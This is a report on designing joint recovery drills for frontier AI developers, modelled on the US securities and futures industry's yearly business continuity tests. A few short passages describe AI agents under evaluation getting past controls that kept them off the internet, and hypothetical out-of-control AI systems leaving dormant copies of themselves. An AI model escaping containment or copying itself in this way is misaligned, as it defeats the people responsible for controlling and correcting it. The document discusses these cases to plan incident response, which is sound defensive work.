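# Joint recovery drills for AI developers: design, minimum activity and what the results can prove

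## What is a recovery drill, and what would an AI developer need to recover?

A recovery drill is a rehearsal in which an organisation practises getting back to normal work after a serious failure, such as a data centre losing power or an intruder getting into the network and forcing staff to rebuild it. An organisation can hold a drill alone, or many firms can take part in a joint drill on the same day, as US securities and futures firms have done voluntarily since 2003 and 2004. AI developers here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Whether joint drills would suit them depends first on what they would have to recover.

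A written recovery plan is a set of predictions, for example that the backup will load, that the engineer named in the plan still works at the company and has the password, and that the second site can carry the traffic. Nobody knows whether these predictions hold until someone tries them, which is the purpose of a drill. A real incident also tests them, all at once. Small security incidents are common, but the large ones that recovery plans are meant for are rare at any one company and do far more damage than the information is worth. In *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) therefore ask organisations to train the people, exercise the plan and test the systems as separate jobs. Doing one of these well is little evidence of doing the others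 well.

### Response, containment and recovery

Incident response means detecting a harmful event, stopping it, investigating it and telling those affected. Containment is the part that stops the event from spreading. An AI developer might contain an incident by halting the jobs running on a group of machines, or by revoking credentials (passwords and access keys) that an intruder has stolen.

Recovery comes afterwards and involves more than switching systems back on. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance, advises organisations to check backups for signs of tampering before using them, to fix the root causes before restored systems go back into production, and to declare the end of recovery against stated criteria. So a system has recovered only when it works, it is safe, and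 the cause of the incident is gone. The guidance also notes that response and recovery used to take a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

The order of the steps matters because responders who lift containment before removing the threat have to start again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes this point about AI systems operating outside anyone's control, a much worse case than a break-in. A hostile system might also have left dormant copies of itself on other devices in the meantime. The framework was written for events that have not happened, so it offers no evidence about how often this would occur, but the reason for the order also applies to an ordinary intruder.

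People in the AI industry often use "incident response" loosely, for anything a company does about incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to tidy this up in May 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities:

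- Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, mostly before anything has gone wrong. It runs in every direction and depends on trust.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority that a qualifying incident has happened. It runs one way, within a set period, and usually because a law or an agreement requires it.
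- Incident response is the real-time work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident, led by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

The Frontier Model Forum treats recovery as part of response, but it is better to judge them separately in drills because a company can be good at one and poor at the other. It might shut down a cluster within minutes and then not know when it is safe to turn it back on. The Forum's brief is more useful where it warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to deal with them, so a record of prompt reports is not evidence of that capacity. The Forum itself works on information sharing, and its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. It told a NIST workshop that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

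### Tabletop exercises, functional exercises and live tests

Grance and colleagues describe a ladder of rehearsals, and each rung gives a different kind of evidence.

The most basic drill is the tabletop exercise, a guided discussion of an imagined incident in which nobody touches a system. It typically lasts two to eight hours. A facilitator describes a scenario, asks the participants what they would do, and then introduces new developments, called injects, such as an alert from a monitoring tool or a news story. A tabletop is inexpensive and good at finding gaps in a plan, such as two teams that each think the other has the authority to shut down a service. It cannot show that a backup loads, and it is a poor guide to how long a recovery takes. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) ran 25 such exercises with 743 participants, mostly students, and point out in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop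 Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* that injects let a team work through an incident of several weeks in a few hours. This is useful for teaching, but it skips the weeks in which most of a real recovery happens.

In a functional exercise, staff do their actual jobs in a simulated environment for several hours to several days. The organisers might tell them that the van with the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late, then watch how they respond. This shows whether people can carry out the procedures under some pressure and whether one team's work reaches the next. The exercise assumes that the real systems would behave like the simulated ones.

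The highest level of drill is the live recovery test, which Grance and colleagues call a "test". Participants switch or restore real systems and measure the result against an outcome they wrote down beforehand. In a small test, they might cut the power to one component. The largest tests check whether a company can move its operations to a backup site, a second data centre or workplace, after a long power failure at the first. This move is called failover. A successful test is much stronger evidence than a good discussion because it shows that a particular system recovered on a particular day in a measured time.

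A live test still has limits. Grance and colleagues advise organisations to avoid peak periods and to notify the people operating the systems well in advance. These precautions are sensible, but they make the test easier than a real emergency. A successful move after a simulated power cut is also little evidence that an organisation could recover from an intruder. And because live tests can cause outages, organisations sometimes run them on a copy of the system, especially when they are not confident of success. Those organisations may therefore get the weakest evidence about whether they can recover.

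*Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), usually uses "drill" to mean an activity that checks one function in one organisation. Grance and colleagues likewise limit their guide to single organisations. A joint recovery drill is larger than what either document covers, so organisers cannot simply take its rules from the standard guidance.

### Recovery time and recovery point

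An organisation can make its claim that it can recover testable by setting two targets. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) defines the recovery time objective as the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the business becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the moment before the failure to which the organisation must be able to restore its data, which limits how much recent work it can lose.

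Suppose a company copies its customer database every six hours, at midnight, 06:00, noon and 18:00, and has set both objectives at six hours. On Wednesday the database fails at 10:00, and staff have it running again from the 06:00 copy at 15:00. The company met both objectives, because the outage lasted five hours and it lost four hours of data. Re-entering the lost work takes another three hours, so customers are back to normal at 18:00, eight hours after the failure. NIST has a third figure for the total time, the maximum tolerable downtime. The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than this to leave time for re-entering lost work.

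If the cause is instead an intruder who got in on Monday at 20:00 and has been altering records ever since, the 06:00 copy still loads perfectly but cannot be trusted. The last copy the company can trust is from Monday at 18:00, so the company loses 40 hours of data with the same backup routine. It also cannot choose the right copy until investigators have worked out when the intruder got in, which may take much longer than restoring the data.

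During training, AI developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume. After a hardware failure, they can use a recent checkpoint. If someone has tampered with the training data, however, the last safe checkpoint may be weeks old, and finding it is a research problem. A drill that only simulates hardware failure would not test whether the developer can find it.

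### What an AI developer may have to recover

At least five different things can go wrong, and "recovered" means something different in each.

- A customer service that is down. It has recovered when customers can use the intended model at normal capacity, with the safety filters and misuse monitoring running as well. A chatbot that came back without its filters would look fine on a status page.

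- A compromised research cluster, meaning the linked machines on which a developer trains and tests models. It has recovered when staff have rebuilt or checked every affected machine, replaced the credentials and closed the way in. Against a very skilled intruder whose methods remain partly unknown, Nelson and colleagues say that an organisation may have to replace the hardware itself, which for a large cluster of AI chips would be a drastic step.

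- Stolen or altered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Altered weights have recovered when the developer is running a version it knows to be sound and has dealt with everything built on the bad one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) sets out how far that reaches: a rollback is only partial until adapters (small add-ons trained on top of a model), cached data and downstream agents have passed their own checks, and even then it covers only the descendants that someone has found. Theft is different, because nobody can un-copy a file. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that one compromised insider could carry off years of research in minutes. After that, "recovered" can only mean that the developer has closed the route and made its plans on the assumption that somebody else has the model.

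- A released model that the developer must withdraw. It has recovered when no customer can reach the model through any channel and a safe replacement is doing its work. If the developer has published the weights, full withdrawal is out of reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's list of options: return to a previous version, end the model's availability or, as a last resort, remove it from the market entirely. The assessment found too little detail on what would trigger such a step. The organisers of a drill would have to settle that before they could start the clock.

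- Agents acting outside their permitted environment. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, often with little supervision, and in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past the controls that kept them off the internet. The situation has recovered when the agents have stopped, nothing they left behind is still running, the gap they used is closed, and the owners of any outside systems they touched know about it and have repaired the damage.

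Recovering an AI agent after an attack takes more than containing the attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, clearly lists the containment steps: revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its task queue and keeping a snapshot for investigators. For recovery, it recommends patching the fault and turning the incident into a repeatable test that the repaired system must pass. Such a test is a good idea because it gives outsiders something to check. For rehearsal, however, the survey recommends periodic tabletop exercises, partly to shorten the time to containment, and these leave the recovery steps untried.

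*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls for rollback to be a tested procedure. Besides the old prompt, the team may need to restore the earlier configuration, the matching versions of tools, the routing settings and a snapshot of the agent's memory. If the agent has written to someone else's system, the developer may have to make a compensating transaction, as a shop does when it refunds a payment. A live test can cover most of this list, but it cannot demonstrate recovery from actions that nobody can reverse, and a drill report that left out this limit would mislead.

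Of the five, only the failed customer service closely resembles what ordinary backup tests cover. The others all require someone to establish that something is no longer there, such as an intruder, a bad descendant or a running agent, and timing the recovery does not help much with that. There is some interest in working on this problem. Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and frameworks and playbooks for incident response came third on the resulting list of cost-effective priorities in AI security. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services, so its ranking deserves slightly less weight.

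### One company's recovery and the sector's coordination

A joint drill might support two different claims. The first is that a particular company can recover. The evidence for that has to come from the company's own systems, and in principle the company could collect it alone. Holding the test jointly adds common rules and perhaps outside witnesses.

The other claim is that the sector can coordinate, meaning that companies can warn one another in time, know whom to call in government, and have plans that still work when several of them are in trouble at once. No company can test this by itself. NIST's contingency guide gives the example of several organisations renting the same backup site from one supplier. If a disaster hits enough of them at once, the site cannot take them all, even though each might have passed its own test there. AI developers that planned to fall back on the same cloud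 provider would have the same problem, and it would only show up if they all tried to move on the same day.

Coordination also includes sharing what goes wrong. NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) advises organisations to improve their recovery plans using lessons from their own and others' incidents. Gekker and colleagues report that when one AI organisation discovers a failure or attack, others often don't learn of it until it recurs.

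Success on one claim does not imply success on the other. Every developer might restore its own systems perfectly while nobody answers the shared emergency line. A joint tabletop exercise could also go well, with the right people on the call making quick, sensible decisions, without any participant learning whether its backups load.

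## How do financial firms run a voluntary industry-wide recovery drill?

US securities and futures firms hold joint live recovery tests one Saturday each October. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, leads the test for shares, bonds, options and payments. The Futures Industry Association (FIA) leads the test for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. Exchanges also use the day for a test required by a federal rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI).

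The tests mainly check whether a firm can still trade from its backup site. No firm can check this alone, because to complete a trade a broker needs an exchange, which matches buyers with sellers, and a clearinghouse, which stands between the two sides and makes sure each gets what the other owes. Many brokers also rely on service bureaus, companies that process trades for them. A broker's backup site could work perfectly on its own and still be unable to complete trades because it can't connect to the clearinghouse's backup site.

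### Origins after September 11, 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 closed the New York stock exchanges until the following Monday. The futures industry began planning a joint drill soon afterwards and held the first one on 9 October 2004, according to FIA (2023). The securities industry began its own series of drills in 2003. Finextra's *US financial markets survive disaster recovery tests* describes an early test on which four associations worked together, including the two that later merged to form SIFMA. The test went beyond earlier checks of connections to include shares, bonds, options, futures and settlement, the final exchange of securities for money. More than 150 firms took part, and 30 of them ran tests for several of their companies.

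The design has changed little since then. FIA's test still checks that firms can work from alternative sites, that backup sites can reach one another and that messages complete the round trip. But more of the staff in SIFMA's drill have joined from home or other remote locations since the 2020 test, which took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The yearly cycle

The drill takes place on one Saturday, and preparing for it takes about three months. The dates for 2026 come from FIA and from SIFMA's web page for participants, *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test*.

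| Step | FIA (futures) | SIFMA (securities) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration opens | 6 August | July |
| First call for participants | 29 July | 16 September |
| Exchanges explain their tests | Webinar on 19 August | Scripts sent on 14 September |
| Main pre-test dates | 26 September and 3 October | 26 September and 10 October |
| Registration closes | 16 October | 16 October |
| Final instructions | Call on 23 October | Sent on 19 October |
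| Test day | 24 October | 24 October |
| Post-mortem call | 28 October | None listed |

On FIA's kick-off call, exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and service providers discuss what the year's test should achieve. In 2026 FIA also scheduled calls in May and July on how round-the-clock trading would affect the drill. The drill takes place on a Saturday because most markets are closed then, and round-the-clock trading would leave no such day. AI developers already have this problem because their services for customers run all week.

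Registration lets each exchange know which firms to expect and whom to contact. SIFMA charges no fee and lets customers register under their service bureau, which can then download a list of them. A vendor in FIA's test asked for the same feature, and another participant said that clients often told their vendors only at the last minute that they wanted to test.

Each exchange then issues written instructions, called a script, that typically list the hours its systems will be open, the products to trade and the orders or files to send. SIFMA also circulates a spreadsheet listing each participating market organisation, the scope of its test, the site it will use and a contact person. By test day, participants know when the simulated failure will happen and how they must respond.

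The pre-test, on one or two earlier Saturdays, usually checks only that the computers at each end can reach each other. MIAX Futures' *Onyx Trading Platform and Clearing System* (2025), a notice to the exchange's clearing members, asked them to connect to a backup server and download any old file. Even this can reveal serious faults. FIA (2024) reported that one exchange had a problem in 2024 that appeared only when it moved to its backup site for the pre-test, and its members could not test their connections before the main day. SIFMA's *Reg SCI Playbook* (2025), the handbook for the compulsory test, asks firms to keep their connection settings unchanged between the pre-test and the test. The published success rates therefore describe systems that many participants had already tried out and repaired, so they are probably higher than an unannounced test would give.

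On the day of the test, FIA opens a conference call that runs until the test is over. In 2023 the kick-off was at 08:30 Eastern time and several exchanges started at 09:00, though participants in earlier time zones had already begun. Exchanges move their work to backup systems, and firms connect from backup data centres, alternative offices or home. FIA wants both ends of each connection to be on backup, but the set-up varies. SIFMA also asks firms and markets to use backup sites, but accepts that some can't for technical reasons.

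A status page shows each exchange in red, yellow or green. In 2023 FIA added a live spreadsheet that the exchanges updated themselves. Several participants liked it because they could see when to start their next test without joining the call. Others could not open it because their firms' security rules blocked the site, and one said getting approval would take at least a month.

When the tests end, exchanges return to their main systems. In the compulsory test, participants must delete all test data before the markets open on Monday, and two of the main clearing organisations set aside Sunday to check that their normal systems are ready. These precautions limit the risk that the test causes an outage.

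FIA then surveys the participants, collects a results form from each exchange and holds the post-mortem. It received 41 survey responses in 2023 and 49 in 2024. SIFMA publishes a short summary of the totals. In the compulsory test, many exchanges write to each firm afterwards. The playbook has standard wording for firms that met the requirements, met them with some issues, or fell short.

### Scripted orders out, simulated confirmations back

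In SIFMA's test, firms connect to the markets from their main or backup sites, and many of them also send scripted transactions and receive simulated confirmations. The playbook for the compulsory test shows in more detail what this involves. For a share trade in 2025, the steps were roughly as follows:

1. The exchanges ran a shortened trading day from 09:30 to 13:00. A broker sent an order, using either a real stock symbol, such as Microsoft's MSFT, or one of the test symbols, such as Nasdaq's ZVZZT.
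2. The exchange matched the order with an opposing one and sent the matched trade to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which clears US share trades.
3. NSCC rejected the trade on purpose and returned a rejection message. This was enough to show that the connection worked in both directions.
4. NSCC separately created simulated trades on the exchanges' behalf, so that brokers could look them up and check that the records reached them.
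5. Between noon and 18:00, firms sent delivery orders, which move securities, and payment orders, which move money, to the Depository Trust Company. The depository processed them as it would on a normal day.

Because of the deliberate rejection, no trade went all the way from the broker's order to settlement. The playbook describes the exercise as a test of each organisation's own backup systems rather than an end-to-end test of the industry. The exercise also doesn't test capacity. A good result is therefore strong evidence that the separate connections work, but weaker evidence that the industry could complete an ordinary day's trades from its backup sites.

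In some markets, the futures test continues past the exchange to the clearing system. In 2023, participants reported that they could not finish the test because trades at one exchange never reached the clearing system. A test that stopped at the exchange would have missed this fault.

Some participants do much less. One data vendor in the 2023 futures test had nobody at work on the Saturday. Its computers recorded the price data arriving from the exchanges, and staff checked the recordings the following week. This is a reasonable test for a company whose only job is to receive data, but it doesn't show how staff would cope. SIFMA's 2025 test was more elaborate and included a simulated auction of US government debt.

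SIFMA did not intend its 2025 test to simulate any particular event, and FIA describes its test as generally not scenario-based, though individual markets may add a scenario. Participants therefore practise failover and communication but do not have to find an intruder or work out which backup they can trust.

### Participation and success rates

The published figures measure different things, so the table is not a ranking. "Market organisations" are the exchanges, clearinghouses, payment systems, data vendors and service bureaus that firms connect to.

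| Test | Who took part | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| FIA, 2023 | 20 exchanges and clearinghouses, 63 clearing brokers, 13 others | 50% to 100% of firms succeeded, depending on the exchange |
| FIA, 2024 | 21 exchanges and clearinghouses, 44 clearing brokers, 31 others | 50% to 100% of firms succeeded, depending on the exchange |
| FIA, 2025 | More than 100 organisations | No success rate |
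| SIFMA, 2025 | About 100 securities firms, more than 80 market organisations | About 98% of test transactions succeeded |
| SIFMA, 2026 | More than 90 entities | "Successful", with no rate by 30 November |

The 98% success rate comes from SIFMA's *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2025) and covers about 1,100 connections. If each connection counts once, about 22 failed, and the successes include connections that failed at first but worked before the test window closed. The failures came from connection problems and wrong settings at firms, and from trouble starting the backup systems at some of the organisations they were trying to reach. SIFMA, which organised the test, thinks the industry could fix such faults fairly quickly in a real event. This may well be right, but the test did not measure it.

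FIA's range looks much worse, although most exchanges in both years had success rates in the nineties. FIA counts a firm as successful at an exchange only if it completed the whole script, a demanding standard that may explain part of the gap. FIA does not name the exchange with the lowest rate or say how many firms tested there. At an exchange with only two firms, one failure would produce a 50% success rate. The 2023 report gives the same range for the share of clearing firms that took part, which is either a coincidence or a mistake, so the lower figure may be unreliable.

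Some of the fall from 63 clearing brokers to 44 may be relabelling. The 2024 report has a new category for 15 firms with "other classifications", and the listed participants add up to 96 in both years. The firms in the 2023 test handled between 60% and 93% of trading volume at the major exchanges, which is more informative than the number of firms.

FIA (2025) announced that participants in the 2025 drill had verified connections in both directions and recovered their processes. The only public figure for success across exchanges that year comes from dxFeed (2026), a press release by a participating data vendor about its own performance. It reported success rates above 95% at exchanges and clearinghouses, along with slow communication and a few delayed moves to backup systems. The figure is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a company with a commercial interest.

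The most recent tests took place on 24 October 2026. SIFMA announced its result two days later, in a statement carried by Traders Magazine (*SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test*, 2026). It reported that more than 90 entities took part, the same round figure it gave for the 2024 test (SIFMA, 2024). In 2025 it used that figure for the organisations that firms could test with (SIFMA, 2025). The figure probably leaves out most of the brokers, so it does not show whether more or fewer firms are joining. FIA had posted no 2026 results on its exercise page by 1 December.

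The word "successful" in these announcements also needs careful interpretation. FIA called the 2024 exercise a success because most organisations had carried out the test, even where they met problems and the result was not what they expected. That is a fair standard for a rehearsal, but it describes the event, and a reader could easily take it as a judgement of the firms.

### A voluntary test beside a compulsory one

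Firms may join SIFMA's test or decline without penalty. SIFMA keeps the results of individual firms and exchanges strictly confidential. It lists the market organisations that took part but does not name the securities firms. FIA also names the exchanges, but when it quotes a complaint about one, it replaces the name with a general description.

Confidentiality probably encourages firms to take part, because a broker that fails does not have to explain itself to its customers. But it also prevents outsiders from seeing which firms failed or whether the same ones fail every year. SIFMA reports that the organisations with problems vary from year to year. In the futures test, however, FIA's 2024 survey found recurring delays at specific exchanges and clearinghouses, and their customers cannot learn this from the public report.

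Regulation SCI adds a duty. Its Rule 1004 applies to exchanges, clearing agencies and certain other market organisations, which the regulation calls SCI entities. Each of them must do three things:

- set standards for choosing the members that, taken together, are the minimum necessary for fair and orderly markets when its recovery plan is in use;
- designate those members and require them to join functional and performance tests of the plan at least once every 12 months;
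- coordinate the testing with other SCI entities across the industry or sector.

The first tests under the rule were due by 2 November 2016. A member that an exchange has named in this way is called a designated participant and cannot simply decline to take part. Each exchange applies its own criteria, so a large broker may have to test with several exchanges on the same day. The rule is meant to keep the market working, and it lets an exchange excuse a small broker whose absence would make little difference.

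The compulsory test is not much more public than the voluntary one. The playbook describes the compulsory test as "not a pass/fail exercise" for the members. Some exchanges publish results because their rulebooks provide for it, while others send each firm a private scorecard.

The rule allows exchanges to spread their tests over the year, but the industry finds it easier to run them all at once. The compulsory test has run in parallel with SIFMA's voluntary one since at least October 2022, when SIFMA (2022) mentioned both. In 2025 nearly all SCI entities took part in both programmes, but technical constraints kept the organisations that clear and settle shares out of the voluntary test.

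Some firms must also take part in the futures test. MIAX Futures made both the 2025 pre-test and the test mandatory for all its clearing members, and warned that failing to confirm participation in the pre-test could lead to disciplinary action. A respondent to FIA's 2023 survey referred to the two exchanges "required of us".

The turnout in finance is therefore poor evidence that firms would hold such a drill if nobody made them. SIFMA does not say how many of its roughly 100 securities firms would have been at work that Saturday anyway. Some participation was still voluntary, since many designated participants also joined SIFMA's test to check connections that the rule does not cover, such as those to bond markets and payment systems. The compulsory test may have made this easier, since the staff were already there and the backup systems were running.

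### What participants complained of

Most public information about problems on test day comes from FIA's surveys. Many respondents reported a smooth test, and one firm finished everything between 09:00 and 11:00. The comments are anonymous and optional, so they do not show how common each problem was, but several problems come up repeatedly.

Timetables caused some of the worst trouble. In 2023 some exchanges were returning to their main systems at 09:00 Chicago time, while others did not move to their backups until after 10:00, so a broker that used several exchanges had to follow all these schedules at once. One exchange opened for only two hours, and a participant said that firms often had difficulty finishing in time. A clearinghouse that was due to test from 09:30 to 13:00 Eastern time did not start until 11:00 and announced its return to normal after 16:30. It never confirmed that it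 had received the participant's trades, and the participant said that similar delays had happened the year before. Under another firm's internal policy, staff should have recorded a failure after four hours, but they waited longer before recording one.

The scripts were also inconsistent. Exchanges used different formats, and some mixed Eastern and Central time. One script did not say which products to trade, so the participant "hunted and pecked for liquidity", trying one product after another to find someone to trade with. Newcomers struggled most, and in two comments, participants described relying on colleagues who had taken part before. Such reliance is a weakness in a recovery drill, because those colleagues may be absent during a real failure.

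Communication was the third main complaint. At one market, traders were supposed to enter orders, but the market did not appear to be open. They did not learn that they should go ahead until someone had asked twice on the FIA call. Another firm tried the conference call, the help desk and several email addresses without getting its connection fixed. There were also too many conference calls to follow. One participant counted as many as eight, including four run by a single clearing organisation.

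Outside vendors made the drill harder. Many brokers reach the exchanges through another company's software, and some vendors had very few staff working on the Saturday or declined to support certain tests. In 2024 some firms missed tests because they did not know their providers were taking part. The status page did not help much, since it could show an exchange as green while the software a broker needed to reach it was down.

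One respondent said that some exchanges did not seem to have moved to their backup lines at all. If so, the firms that connected to them had tested less than they thought.

In the 2024 exercise, a few brokers had the wrong credentials, and a couple could not reach an exchange's system because they had written fixed network addresses into their software. The same exchange found that it had set a clearing date wrongly, which gave some test trades two different dates. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed all of these mistakes.

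Problems found with the drill itself have not always been fixed quickly. After the 2023 test, FIA hoped to simplify its two-step registration, but many participants were still asking for a single step in 2024. Complaints about the format and distribution of scripts also continued. FIA can offer a template and pass on complaints, but the exchanges write their own scripts and choose their own hours. The 2025 playbook for the compulsory test includes a standard script template and sets out three levels of standardisation. At the lowest level, each exchange keeps its own outline and standardises only the labels for key items.

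## How much must a participant do before its result is conclusive?

Each exchange decides how much a firm must do on the day of the drill, and it is usually very little. In October 2026, Cboe, which runs several US exchanges for shares, options and futures, required its designated participants to complete at least two executions on each exchange that had named them. An execution is a trade in which the exchange has matched the firm's order with somebody else's. Buying and selling both count, but orders and quotes (standing offers to trade at a price) count only if they result in a trade. The firm must also connect to the exchange's secondary site, and Cboe may discipline a designated firm that doesn't take part.

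MIAX's *Reg SCI / SIFMA BCP Testing on Saturday, October 24, 2026* (2026) sets a slightly different minimum. Brokers must send two orders and receive one execution, using any of ten listed options or three listed share symbols. A separate rule for the options exchanges calls for one execution and one two-sided quote or order, meaning a simultaneous offer to buy and sell. Designated members must also keep their connection to the backup site for 12 months after MIAX notifies them.

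The minimum is even lower for clearing, which follows the trade. In 2024 the clearing organisations under the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) mostly accepted proof, such as a screenshot, that a participant had sent one message and received one, according to SIFMA's playbook for the compulsory test.

Cboe encourages other members to volunteer but sets no minimum activity for them, so a volunteer could log in, do nothing and still have taken part. Turnout is therefore a poor measure of how many firms tested anything.

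### Why a completed trade is better evidence than a connection

The simplest way to check a connection is a ping, a tiny message that the machine at the other end sends straight back. A successful ping shows that the two machines can reach each other. The exchange's trading software plays no part in it and could be down the whole time. For a trade to go through, all of the following have to work:

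1. The network carries messages in both directions.
2. The exchange's backup system accepts the firm's login.
3. The backup system can read the order and recognises the product.
4. The exchange matches the order with another one.
5. The report of the trade gets back to the firm.

A ping would probably have missed two problems that firms have had with the middle items on this list. FIA reported that in the 2024 futures drill, some customers' software had stored old security tokens, the digital passes issued at login, and had trouble reconnecting. In the 2023 drill, one firm connected to both exchanges it was required to test with, but an internal fault stopped it from submitting a trade on one.

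Some organisers want firms to do more than confirm a connection. SIFMA's *Reg SCI vs Industry Test 2026* (2026) includes a request from the Options Clearing Corporation, which clears US options trades, for firms to send and receive actual data instead of stopping at the classic "Ping test". A participant in the 2023 futures drill similarly wanted the pre-tests to include dummy trades. Published results may not show how much firms did. The "round-trip connectivity" in FIA's announcement for 2025 could mean anything from a ping to a cleared trade, because a ping also makes a round trip.

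Requiring an execution creates a problem, because a trade needs two sides and few people are trading on a Saturday. If a broker's order finds no match, the broker misses the minimum even though its systems work. Cboe's trade desk will therefore help to match orders where necessary. SIFMA's 2024 playbook similarly proposes a "responder" that would trade against firms' orders from time to time. Such trades are artificial, but they are appropriate because the drill is supposed to test systems rather than market demand.

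But two trades take seconds, so they can't show that a backup site would cope with a normal day. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, has a minimum of four hours. According to NDTV Profit's *What If NSE Or BSE Goes Down?*, exchanges there have until 1 March 2027 to adopt drills that run for at least that long under realistic trading loads and move from the main site to the backup during the session. The old requirement was a full trading day. IANS's *SEBI proposes tighter tech resilience norms for MIIs* (2026) reports that SEBI proposed the shorter drill after exchanges argued that whole sessions were cumbersome. SEBI's rule is for exchanges and Cboe's is for brokers, so they aren't direct alternatives, but only SEBI's covers load and endurance. However, the four hours include the switch, so an exchange that took three hours to move would trade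 from its backup for an hour at most.

### Which side has to be on backup?

In SIFMA's voluntary test, a connection between a firm and a market counts only if at least one of them is working from a backup site. This sensibly excludes connections between two organisations' normal systems, which would not test recovery.

The connections that do count can still prove different things. If only the exchange moves to its backup, a completed trade is evidence about that backup and the broker's route to it, but the broker's own backup remains untested. If only the broker moves, the test doesn't cover the exchange's backup. A disaster that closed both main sites would force traffic onto the route between the two backups, which is tested only when both sides are on backup.

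Firms in the compulsory test have the same freedom. SIFMA's 2024 playbook allowed designated participants to trade from their main systems, and strongly encouraged those that did to check the connection from their backup separately. A broker could therefore meet its legal obligation every year without ever trading from its backup site.

Some organisations also run several "hot" sites at the same time, and traffic shifts automatically if one fails. SIFMA did not require anyone to shut one down in 2025, so an organisation that kept its normal set-up never triggered the automatic shift, which is the part most worth testing.

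### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A respondent to FIA's 2023 survey asked exchanges for a better "minimum requirement for considering the test as being successful". Neither FIA nor SIFMA has one definition for the whole industry, but the exchanges' rules and the participants' complaints suggest these:

- A participant **passes** if it completes the minimum activity from the site named in the script, within the time allowed, and the organisation at the other end confirms it.
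- It **fails** if it had a fair chance to do this and could not, because of a fault in its own systems, staff or suppliers.
- The result is **inconclusive** if the participant did too little, or the other side confirmed too little, to show whether it can recover.

The firm that connected to two exchanges but could not submit a trade on one of them clearly failed at that exchange. It passed at the other if that exchange confirmed its trade. The firm's description of the day to FIA as a success "to an extent" is roughly accurate.

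Other cases in FIA (2023) are harder. In one, a clearinghouse started late and never confirmed a participant's trades. The participant's result is inconclusive, because it sent the trades but nobody established that they arrived in usable form. The clearinghouse failed on this account, because it had a fair chance to confirm the trades and didn't. The same event can therefore give two organisations different verdicts. The firm with a four-hour limit in its internal policy eventually recorded a failure after a similar delay. Counting such a delay as a failure is a good rule for judging the link as a whole, since customers in a real emergency wouldn't care whose fault it was, but it would be unfair as a verdict on the firm.

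Another participant could not finish because an exchange and clearing organisation was unavailable for most of the day. That participant's result is also inconclusive, and the way an organiser counts such results can greatly change the published success rate. Suppose ten brokers try to test at an exchange. Six pass, one fails through its own fault, and three cannot connect because the exchange is down. The success rate is 60% if the organiser counts those three as failures, 86% if it excludes them, and 90% if it counts them as passes because they did nothing wrong. Publishing all three counts (six passes, one failure and three inconclusive results) avoids having to choose among these rates.

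The exchanges that apparently never moved to their backup lines are the most troublesome case. Orders go out and confirmations come back, so the test looks like a pass on the day and nobody has a reason to investigate, yet the result is inconclusive about the exchange's backup. Under SIFMA's rule, the connection would still be valid if the firm was on its own backup. Organisers could easily find out whether an exchange had switched by recording which site handled each trade.

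Participants would also need to record which version of the system they used. In a proposal about options trading, SIFMA's 2024 playbook warns that exchanges must run their normal configuration or they won't be testing a real failover. FIA's status page for the October 2026 futures drill (FIA, 2026) included a note from Bitnomial, a small US exchange, about a failover "in UAT". UAT usually stands for user acceptance testing, which takes place on a separate copy of the system. If Bitnomial meant this, its three-hour failover tested the copy and is only indirect evidence about the live exchange.

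The same page marks most venues as finished, but the rows for two exchanges are empty. Those exchanges may have stayed out of the drill, or nobody may have filled in their rows. "Testing complete" could mean only that the testing hours were over, so it doesn't establish a venue's result. A firm may not know its own result for some time. After the 2023 drill, one company was still trying to learn whether a service provider had taken part, because its internal result depended on the answer.

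Since at least 2020, SIFMA has declined to treat the compulsory test as pass/fail. Its playbook for that year calls for further analysis after an unsuccessful test to find out whether the firm or the exchange was at fault, which is fair to the firms. But the same playbook sets a minimum of two orders and refers to the criteria that two clearing organisations would use to judge success, so the test did in effect have a pass mark.

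The standard letters in the 2024 playbook do not provide for an inconclusive result. A firm whose exchange never opened would presumably be told that it had fallen short, with an explanation. The message sent on the evening of the test confirms only that the firm connected and sent at least one order, and that much activity would not satisfy Cboe.

### What does SIFMA's 98% measure?

SIFMA's 2025 summary gives two inconsistent accounts of its headline figure. The opening pages report about 1,100 connections between firms and markets, and a success rate of about 98% for test transactions on those connections. The results section reports about 1,100 "test interactions", nearly all successful, and includes a note that defines an interaction as a successful connection. Taken literally, that definition means no interaction can fail, so the success rate should be 100%.

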